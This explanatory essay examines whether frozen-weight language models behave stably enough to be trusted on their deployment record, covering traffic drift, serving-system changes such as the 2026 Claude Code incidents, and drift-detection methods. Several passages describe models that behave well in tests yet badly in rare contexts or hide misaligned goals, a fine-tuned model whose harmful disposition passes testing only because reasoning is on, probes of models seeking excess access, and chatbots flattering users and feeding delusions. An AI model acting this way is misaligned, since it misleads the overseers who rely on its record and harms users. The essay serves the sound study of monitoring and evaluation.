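# Frozen-weight AI models and empirical trust: does a fixed model behave stably enough to be trusted on its record?

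## What the argument says and why it is made

A large language model is a program that continues text. How it does so depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In almost every model now in public use, the weights are frozen, meaning they stay the same from release until the developer puts out a new version.

Nobody can yet tell from a large model's weights what it will do or what it aims at. Many researchers find that alarming. Others reply that it need not matter much, because the weights of a frozen model don't change, huge numbers of people use it, and its developer can count how often it goes wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did work. On this view, people can come to trust a model in the same way, from its record.

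The reply is attractive and partly right, but it combines several claims of quite different strength. The first problem is establishing exactly what is frozen.

### What stays fixed

A model takes some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "the kettle is on the", "stove" would get a high probability and "senator" a tiny one. The surrounding software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Bilinski (2026) points out in a primer that a chatbot's answer takes many runs of the model to produce, though it appears on the screen as one block.

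Because of the random pick, the same weights can give two different answers to the same question. The weights fix only the probability of each possible answer to each possible input.

That input, everything the model receives before it answers, is usually called the context. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, results from tools such as a web search, and notes that software has stored from earlier sessions. Changing a few words of it changes the odds.

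During training, software runs the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Later rounds steer the model toward useful answers and away from harmful ones. The developer then stops adjusting the weights, tests the model and deploys it to users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, users get the same model that testers examined, and the test results stay valid until the next update.

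The drawback of fixed weights is that the model can't learn on the job. An imaginary coding assistant in the same essay, whose training ended in January, has no information about software released in March, and it repeats a mistake even after a user has corrected it a hundred times. (Some chatbots can use a name the user gave last week, but only because software has copied a stored note into the context.) There is strong commercial pressure for models that keep learning in use, but every test result for such a model would start to go out of date on the day of release. At the start of 2026, the largest models did not yet learn this way.

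### Why people want a substitute for understanding

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the standard account of the worry in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Ordinary software does something because a programmer wrote it in, Amodei explains. Developers of AI models set the conditions for growth, much as a gardener does, but nobody designs the mechanism that emerges. Researchers at Anthropic have found over 30 million "features", internal patterns that match recognizable concepts, in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. So a developer cannot determine what a trained model will pursue by examining its internals. If the model has been honest in every test, training may have produced something like a general disposition to honesty, or honesty may just have scored well in all the situations that training covered.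 The model's behavior would look the same in both cases until a new kind of situation came up.

Amodei bet in 2025 that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, would become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. Companies are already deploying models, and anyone who uses one in the meantime is relying on some other kind of evidence. The argument from the record is an attempt to explain why that might be reasonable.

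### The five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. The weights of a deployed model do not change while people use it.
2. So the model's behavior in use is a stable quantity. Each kind of failure has a rate, and the rate that someone measures this month will still hold next month.
3. Developers monitor use on a huge scale and release new models in stages, so they can measure these rates and catch problems while few people have access.
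4. Medicine trusts drugs of unknown mechanism on evidence of this kind.
5. So a good record in use justifies trust in a model, even if nobody can explain how it works.

No single author appears to make the whole argument. It is a reconstruction, and people who accept one part of it do not always accept the rest.

Premise 1 comes close to describing current practice, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative states it outright. But it holds only between updates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update models after release and that businesses fine-tune them (train them further for their own purposes). Either change can shift how readily a model refuses a harmful request or accepts oversight. Companies also disclose little about when they update, so users often can't tell when a model has changed. The premise also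 covers only the weights. A developer can rewrite the standing instructions, swap the tools or send some questions to a different model without changing the weights, so the history of these changes matters here as much as the version history.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who blogs as halvar.flake, comes closest to stating it in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025). Dullien argues that an AI model is a function that generates sequences of words, and that safety means putting a bound on the probability of the undesirable ones. The probability of any single sequence is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If someone could add up the results for every undesirable sequence, they could state that the model will produce one "once every N model evaluations". Nobody can do this at present, partly because nobody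 can define "undesirable" except by giving examples, so the practical substitute is to count failures in real use.

But the same essay also supports an objection. Dullien notes that for any undesirable output, some context makes it as likely as it can be. A failure rate therefore depends on both the weights and the traffic, meaning the mix of inputs that users send. If a model gives bad advice mostly on medical questions, and the share of medical questions triples, its failure rate rises even though the weights haven't changed. Premise 2 requires the rate to be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. Frozen weights ensure this only if the traffic and the surrounding software also stay the same.

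There are reasons to doubt that a fixed model's behavior stays stable. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues that once users adapt to a system, the model becomes part of the process that generates the data about it. For example, people learn what a chatbot is good for and bring it different problems. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a deployed model as an adaptive system and recommends alarms for sudden changes of regime, which would be unnecessary if its behavior were constant. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior across several of OpenAI's ChatGPT models. In the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and its successor. They acknowledge that part of this variation probably comes from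 changes to the instructions and other adjustments during deployment, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of traffic. It does count against the simple version of premise 2, in which a model has one rate and keeps it. Long conversations and deliberate attacks by users give further reason to doubt the premise, since both push the context far from the average.

The case for premise 3 comes mainly from developers. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* commits the company to "iterative deployment", releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each. A later OpenAI post, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it fixed them. The scale of use is also large. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million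 conversations for their study, a small share of ChatGPT's use. How much this monitoring can establish depends on how many conversations someone checks and on whether the failure in question would be visible in a log.

### Medicine as the model

Premise 4 has the longest history, because doctors were arguing about opaque software well before chatbots. Nabla's *AI in Healthcare* (2023) summarizes a discussion in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared medical AI to treatments whose mechanisms remain unknown. He said that the answer lies in testing and clinical trials "more than explainability", and added that passengers trust a taxi driver's brain without being able to explain it.

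Bioethicists have objected to this argument. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, calls it the "proof is in the pudding" argument and replies that a drug's mechanism is constant, so if the same pill affects two patients differently, the patients differ. Stier then distinguishes locked AI systems, whose algorithm stays fixed after approval, from adaptive ones, which keep changing. The reply applies mainly to adaptive systems, so a defender of frozen models can accept it and still rely on the argument. Frozen models still face a narrower objection, which is that even a locked system may receive new kinds of data, and nobody can be sure it will handle them as it handled the old ones. This is the objection to premise 2 applied to medicine.

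*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reproduces a rebuttal to the drug analogy. People often assume that drug trial results carry over to ordinary practice, but a machine-learning model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city because the inputs there differ, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* finds the analogy misguided for another reason, which is that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, for example, because somebody has to understand how it can fail.

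None of this defeats the analogy, which was never meant to be exact. Medicine does tolerate black boxes, so the question becomes whether AI models are monitored anywhere near as well as drugs, which are subject to trials, outside regulation and mandatory reporting of harm.

### From the record to trust

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, comes closest to asserting premise 5. In a 2025 interview with VentureBeat, Kapoor called interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behavior and warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate what they don't fully understand. Kapoor judges a system by whether it performs reliably in real conditions, but also supports filters, checks on the output and limits on what a model can reach. These would still give some protection if the record turned out to be misleading.

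Although OpenAI is enthusiastic about deployment, its statement of principles describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This matters because developers replace their models every few months, and each model's record covers only that model. Two kinds of evidence bear directly on whether a record justifies trust: forecasts of misbehavior later checked against real traffic, and the history of what happened when a new model was much more capable than the one before.

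The objectors attack at different points.

- Amodei holds that outward behavior is unreliable evidence about deceit in particular, since deceit is the very thing that would make behavior misleading, and compares the method to asking people whether they are terrorists.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, argues in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that a friendly persona is no sign of anything friendly underneath.
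- The philosopher Marcus Arvan, writing in Scientific American, claims to have proved that no amount of good behavior in tests or early use can rule out misaligned goals that show themselves later.
- The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), supports iterative deployment for now but expects abrupt changes between models that will make old safeguards fail, and thinks the policy works only if developers use it to find out when to stop.
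- Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, complained according to Fortune (2025) that the company's framing tips it toward release unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Arvan's argument seems the weakest of these. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite record, including aspirin's, so the argument rules out certainty but leaves open how much confidence a record can support. Arvan also worries about what a model may learn later, and freezing the weights partly addresses that. Amodei's objection is harder to answer because freezing doesn't address it. If the weights at release already make a model behave well in ordinary contexts and badly in some rare one, the frozen model will stably keep doing both, and the log will show no bad behavior until the rare context occurs.

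### Two kinds of trust

"Trust" can mean confidence that ordinary failures are rare, or that catastrophic ones are. If a model invents a source in one conversation out of 5,000, a sample of a million conversations would contain about 200 cases. That is enough for a decent estimate, and a moderate error in the estimate would do little harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million would miss it about nine times out of ten, but a service that handles a billion conversations would encounter it roughly a hundred times.

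In *Safety Cases*, a guide to how developers might justify releasing advanced AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) show what the second kind of trust would require. They define a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of, for example, thousands of deaths. They suggest requiring developers to argue that the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period of deployment is below a threshold such as 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse outcomes. One of their four types of argument closely resembles the reply from the record: the system has behaved well in a wide variety of circumstances and will continue to do so. The two main threats they see to this argument are distribution shift and what they call black swans, inputs too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use. They think ruling out both for advanced systems will likely require fundamental advances in research.

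Some of the disagreement between the two camps probably comes from confusing these two kinds of trust. LeCun was talking about medical tools and Kapoor largely about products with other safeguards, where ordinary failures make up most of the risk. Amodei and MIRI are talking about catastrophic failures. A clinic choosing software to transcribe appointments mostly needs the first kind of trust, which a few months of careful records could supply. A company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised for days on its own servers also needs the second kind.

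## What freezing the weights fixes

Take one complete input, the whole context, and call it x. Suppose that the weights stay the same and so does the serving system, the instructions, settings, software and hardware around them. The model then has a fixed chance of failing on x. Call it f(x). It might be 1 in 50 for a hard tax question and 1 in a billion for converting miles to kilometers. Let q(t, x) be the share of traffic that consists of x at time t. Apart from luck in the counting, the failure rate that a developer observes is the average of f, weighted by traffic:

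r(t) = Σₓ q(t, x) f(x)

Freezing the weights fixes f but not q. Premise 2 requires r to stay constant, which it will if the traffic mix stays constant or if f is nearly the same for all the inputs whose shares change. For example, if the model is equally good at Python and JavaScript, people could switch from asking about one to asking about the other without changing the rate. Changes in opposite directions might also cancel out, but only by chance.

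Engineers have long used this formula for ordinary software, where they call q the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies it to chatbots and points out that each user has a profile too, so two people can use the same program and experience different failure rates. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose work was nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second would get about 13% wrong answers, while someone with the reverse mix would get about 41%.

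The formula also assumes a fixed definition of failure. If a developer rewrites the grading rules, the measured rate can change even though f and q have not.

### Random answers, constant odds

Software picks each token at random, so f(x) is a probability rather than a yes or no. This randomness doesn't violate stationarity.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent choosing its next step in a refund dispute. The model's scores translate into a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of passing the case to a human, 14.2% of asking a question and 1.9% of denying the request. Suppose a denial would be a failure. The agent might deny one customer's request and not the next customer's identical one, but the chance of denial is 1.9% both times and will still be 1.9% next year. In 10,000 such cases there would be about 190 denials, though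 the count would usually fall anywhere between 160 and 220 by luck alone.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) treats the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, as one more input, which makes the program deterministic. Software draws seeds the same way every month, so the seeds are the one part of the input whose distribution doesn't drift. If a fixed system's failure rate changes, the cause must be in the rest of the input.

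Variety in wording is therefore weak evidence of instability. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) repeated the same prompts to two small models at an ordinary temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Nearly every answer was worded differently, but the share of bad answers could still have been constant. Temperature does affect f. In the refund example, halving it cuts the chance of a denial from 1.9% to 0.1%, and doubling it raises the chance to 7.9%. So the temperature counts as part of the serving system, and a developer who changes it gets a new f.

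### How far the rate can move

Traffic never stays exactly the same, so it matters how much damage a given change in traffic can do. There is a simple limit. Compare two months, s and t, and sort the inputs into those whose share grew and those whose share shrank. Shares add up to 1 in both months, so the total growth equals the total shrinkage. This amount, d, is the total variation distance between the two mixes:

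d = ½ Σₓ |q(t, x) − q(s, x)|

It is the fraction of one month's traffic that someone would have to replace to get the other month's mix. Now suppose that f is never below a and never above b. In the worst case, all the traffic that disappeared had failure chance a and all the traffic that replaced it has failure chance b. The rate then rises by d × b − d × a. The same reasoning applies to a fall, so

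|r(t) − r(s)| ≤ d(b − a) ≤ d

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) contains a short proof of the same inequality for any bounded measure of loss.

This is reassuring for common failures. If a model gets 10% of questions wrong and 1% of its traffic changes, the new error rate must lie between 9% and 11%, regardless of which inputs changed or why.

The limit is nearly useless for rare failures because it is an absolute amount, and a rare failure's rate is tiny by comparison. A failure that happened once in 100 million conversations could rise to about once in 100 after the same 1% change in traffic without exceeding the limit.

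In a less extreme case, a model fails on 1 in 100 million ordinary inputs and on 1 in 100 documents in an obscure file format. At first, these documents make up 1 in 10 million inputs. Then a popular app starts producing them, and their share grows to 1 in 10,000.

| Per billion inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the special class | 100 | 100,000 |
| Failures on ordinary inputs | 10 | 10 |
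| Failures on the special class | 1 | 1,000 |
| All failures | 11 | 1,010 |

The overall failure rate has risen about ninetyfold, though only 0.01% of traffic changed and the model didn't change. The early record would have given little warning, since an investigator who studied all of the first 11 failures would have found ten ordinary inputs and one odd case. The original overall rate, 1 in 91 million, never applied to the people with the strange files, whose inputs failed once in 100 times from the beginning.

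There is also a relative limit. If no kind of input has grown more than k-fold as a share of all inputs, the failure rate can't have grown more than k-fold either. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) presents an additive and a multiplicative technique side by side and notes that the choice depends on what one is willing to assume. The relative limit covers rare failures, but its assumption is hard to check. In the example, k is 1,000, and finding that out would have required measuring the share of a class that made up one input in 10 million. For a kind of input that nobody had sent before, k is infinite.

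Measuring d isn't easy either. Long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so a developer has to sort traffic into categories, such as coding or medical questions, and compare their shares. This can only understate the true change, because shifts inside a category don't show up. A company could see a steady share of medical questions all year and not notice that most of them now arrived in a different format. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the prompt format, but not the meaning, changed the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

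Williams and colleagues made a comparison that comes close to isolating q. They had one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, continue conversations from its own deployment and from that of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, using the same test software both times. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, the rates differed by at most about 2.5-fold. This supports the defender, since it suggests that the ordinary drift of ChatGPT traffic between two releases had a limited effect. But a sample can show this only for failures common enough to appear in it, and the formula allows the most change in the rarer ones.

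### What a constant f is worth

Even so, freezing gives a developer a lot. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, reported in its discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019) that the AI devices it had allowed onto the market by then were typically locked, like the fixed systems Stier describes. In the paper's terms, a locked algorithm should give the same result for the same input. A frozen language model does this if "result" means the probability of each answer.

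One benefit is that one user's conversations can't change the weights that other users get. Someone might spend a month getting a chatbot to say that vaccines are poison, and the next user would still get the model that the developer tested. A model that learned from its conversations could repeat the claim to other users.

The copies are also exact. A service can run the same model on thousands of machines, and a conversation on any of them is evidence about all the others, so a record builds up far faster than it could for a single employee. But the copies share every fault, so an input that reliably makes one copy fail will make them all fail.

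The biggest advantage is probably that investigators can replay a failure, which doctors can't do with a patient who has had a fatal reaction to a drug. Suppose a model gives someone dangerous advice and the log contains the full context. An investigator can run that context another 1,000 times. If ten of the answers are dangerous, f for this input is about 1 in 100. The investigator can then delete parts of the context until the failure stops, work out what triggered it, and try a repair on the same input.

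Reproducing a model's exact words is difficult in practice. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model will, in principle, produce the same tokens if they have the same weights, context and stream of random numbers, and their arithmetic is identical. Live services don't keep the arithmetic identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the AI company turned randomness off, sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

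The cause was rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When the researchers rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on load, all 1,000 answers matched.

That fix slows the system down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a version that gives each request its own seed, so that even randomly sampled answers can be reproduced. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact reproducibility slowed down every request processed alongside it, and total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why such methods are still used mostly for debugging and verification. Without them, *Vosti*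 (2026) notes, an operator may be unable to reproduce a request without recreating the load and stored computations it originally ran with.

Losing exact replay seems to weaken the argument from the record only a little. An investigator mostly needs to know how often the model fails, and many reruns give a good estimate of that even if no two answers match. Exact replay matters more when the failure was a fluke that 1,000 reruns might not produce again. If the model is an agent that searches the web or edits files, the log must also contain what the tools returned, or the rerun will start from different information.

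A constant f also lets testers measure how often a model fails on a class of inputs before that class becomes common. In the file-format example, testing 1,000 inputs from the special class would produce about ten failures, while a random sample of the early traffic would need about a billion inputs to produce one such failure. Once testers knew f for the class, they could calculate how many failures to expect if its share of traffic rose to 1 in 10,000. Zhao describes the general method of testing failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then correcting for the difference. It works well, but only for classes that somebody has thought of.

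### Employees, drugs and ordinary software

With a human employee, f itself changes. People learn, get tired and fall out with their managers, so a reference from five years ago may be out of date. A frozen model doesn't change in these ways, which also means it doesn't learn from its mistakes.

A drug is a closer match, because the molecule stays the same while the patients vary. Carbamazepine, a medicine for epilepsy and nerve pain, occasionally causes life-threatening skin reactions. Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues (2026), in *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine*, put the incidence of the worst reactions at 1 in 400 among Han Chinese patients and 1 in 20,000 among Europeans. A gene variant that is common in parts of Asia and rare in Europe accounts for much of the difference. In one study, doctors tested 4,855 Han Chinese patients and withheld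 the drug from the 372 who carried the variant. Past rates implied about ten cases among the patients who took it, but none occurred.

So the old overall rate, about 1 in 435, was an average of two very different risks. If carriers accounted for nearly all the cases, their risk was about 1 in 33, and everyone else's was close to zero. Stier is right that a drug's mechanism stays constant, but here the same mechanism produced a fiftyfold difference between populations. An excellent record in Europe, though accurate, would have been a poor guide to prescribing in China. Drugs do have one advantage over chatbots, because a population's genes take generations to change, while a chatbot's traffic can change in an afternoon.

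Ordinary software is the closest comparison to a frozen model. Most programs involve no randomness, so a given input in a given state either triggers a fault or doesn't, and f(x) is either 0 or 1. They still fail unpredictably, because nobody knows all the inputs that trigger faults or when one will arrive. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each surfaced, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. A program can contain many such faults and still be dependable, as long as people keep using it in the same way.

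Safety engineers have had to decide when a service record counts as evidence for such software. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) show mathematically that its failures will look like random events with a constant rate if the failures are rare and independent and the process that triggers them is stationary. The record must also come from a representative environment, and someone must notice and record every failure.

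They illustrate the danger with two well-known accidents. The Ariane 4 rocket had a long run of successful launches, and engineers reused part of its software in Ariane 5. The new rocket flew a different path with greater horizontal acceleration. A number in the old code went outside the range its programmers had thought possible, the computers crashed, and the 1996 test flight failed.

The other case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that the machines had delivered 50,000 treatments before the first incident. One of the faults had been in the software from the start, but it appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. New operators were too slow to do that, so the fault began to hurt patients only after operators had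 gained experience.

Schäbe and Braband also conclude that software usually has to count as a different component after a bug fix, so the old record no longer covers it.

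## Changes in the system that serves the model

The failure chance f(x) stays constant only while the serving system does, and developers change their serving systems often. In an app, software adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), sets how long the model should reason before it answers, picks a server and sometimes filters the reply. Other programs usually reach the model through an API, a connection that skips much of this.

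Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared ChatGPT's behavior in the app and through the API. They had a second AI model play a trusting user with strange beliefs, for example that everyday noise contained secret messages, and graded each of ChatGPT's replies over 20 turns. With GPT-4o, behaviors such as flattery and feeding the delusion scored nearly twice as high through the API as in the app. The app pointed the user to outside help about 40 times as often as the API did. OpenAI offers that API model so that people can test how the app behaves. The comparison used only 14 conversations per route. The researchers also had to assume that the underlying model was the same, so part of the gap could come from different weights.

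### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a much better documented case. In early 2026, users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes, all in the software around the model. As the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted, the models themselves did not cause the problems.

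On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, and users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could have switched back to high, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

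The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Engineers wanted Claude Code to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, Claude Code kept discarding the reasoning at every later turn. This left the model with hardly any record of why it had taken its earlier steps, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug got past human and automated reviews, several layers of automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

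On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a line to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers deleted lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop linked to this line for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

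Someone who used Opus 4.6 on the default settings throughout would have met five different systems in 47 days:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Reasoning effort | Bug in stale sessions | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to March 26 | 22 | Medium | No | No |
| March 26 to April 7 | 12 | Medium | Yes | No |
| April 7 to April 10 | 3 | High | Yes | No |
| April 10 to April 16 | 6 | High | No | No |
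| April 16 to April 20 | 4 | High | No | Yes |

That counts only the changes Anthropic described. A failure rate averaged over the whole period would mix all five.

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The company credits users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. This partly supports premise 3, because users' complaints led to repairs. But users complained because the assistant was interfering with their work. If a change made a model slightly more willing to help with something dangerous, the people who benefited would have no reason to report it.

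It was also hard for users to find the cause. When one user posted a detailed analysis, a member of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that one of the changes it discussed hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself.

### Faults in routing and hardware

Anthropic had a similar problem in August and September 2025, when faults deeper in the system made several Claude models give worse answers. The company explained the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The first sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), it began on August 5 and affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread work between servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%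 of Sonnet 4 requests. Among requests made to Claude through Google's cloud service, fewer than four in a million went to the wrong servers.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the other two faults. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from three models, over periods of four to nine days. A hidden error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It interfered with the step that selects the most probable tokens, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Replaying a bad conversation on a healthy server would not have revealed the fault.

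These faults limit one advantage of frozen weights. Every copy of a model has the same weights, but Anthropic runs its copies on three kinds of hardware. A good record on one kind is evidence about how the model behaves on another only if both compute the same thing.

Anthropic's tests also missed the 2025 faults. Willison quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which helped hide the damage. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Developers have good reasons for such rules, but the rules make part of the record hard to consult when something goes wrong.

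Both postmortems concern the quality of answers, and neither describes a model becoming dangerous. Changes at other companies have been more worrying. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached people using the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

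### New weights under an old name

Developers can also replace the weights while keeping the model's name. This makes premise 1 false, unlike the faults above, which made premise 2 false.

An update can sharply change a model's performance on a task. In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The prompt asked the model to work step by step, which the March version did. The June version tended to answer at once and called almost every number composite, which would score about 50% because half the numbers were prime. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%.

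None of this shows that a fixed model drifts. The two versions were separate snapshots with dates attached, and OpenAI's API offered both.

Kirgis and colleagues found what looks more like an unannounced change. In early October 2025 they ran their 14 conversations with ChatGPT-5 through the API and compared the results with a run from mid-August, shortly after the model's launch. Bad behaviors outweighed good ones about tenfold in August, but good ones outweighed bad ones in October. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a change in the test is an unlikely explanation.

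However, they used the name gpt-5-chat-latest, which refers to whichever snapshot ChatGPT is running at the time. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the weights, the instructions or something else. The change was also an improvement, so anyone relying on the August record would have been too pessimistic.

### Measuring a shift

Two runs of an unchanged model can give different scores, so testers need to know how large a difference chance alone can produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford, sets out a method modeled on how laboratories check a scale. The main test has 30 questions about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task requires. Each question comes in six wordings, and another AI model labels each answer as aligned or not.

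Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two runs was zero, so any gap was noise, typically about 3 percentage points. Kaplan then created real changes of controlled strength to detect by fine-tuning copies of a model on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

The last step is to state the smallest shift that the test would catch 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and between 6.5 and 11 points for less consistent models. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so a better judge would hardly help.

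For rare failures, the same reasoning gives the approximate number of independent replies that a tester needs from each version to tell a failure rate p₁ from a rate p₂:

n ≈ 2.8² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 replies per version, which is also Kaplan's figure. Distinguishing one in a million from two in a million would take about 24 million.

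One of the models Kaplan tested, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, a copy trained on data in which 75% of the answers were harmful scored only 1.2 points below a copy trained on correct answers, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points below. On medical questions that had not appeared in training, this copy gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. A tester who used the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed it. If a business had later turned reasoning off to save money, the model would have behaved very differently with the same weights.

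Anthropic's March 4 change involved the same kind of setting but reduced reasoning rather than switching it off, which may be much less risky. In Kaplan's experiments, just 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the shift in the 75% copy.

The result shows that a setting can hide a change in a model, but not how often this happens in commercial products. Kaplan tested two small models, with 8 to 9 billion weights each, and created the drift deliberately by fine-tuning. The study did not test closed models or providers' real updates. The training answers contained no reasoning, which may partly explain why reasoning hid their effect. The serving system also affected the measurements. Readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points across server instances, as much as the smallest shift the test could detect, though some of that variation may have been noise.

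### Checking from outside

Kaplan's method requires hundreds of questions per check. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) developed a cheaper way for API users to detect changes in a model. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the API's reported probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages and flagged only large shifts. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at one OpenAI model's prices.

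Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models, and flagged 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. Customers might have expected these models to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

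The same data contain some of the best evidence for trusting frozen models. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate for the whole sample, they would have shown about six, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Some providers can evidently keep a model steady for months if they choose to.

Most APIs don't report probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a version that needs only the text of the reply. They look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply, because a tiny change in the model will then make one more likely than the other. Over 23 days they found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many weights.

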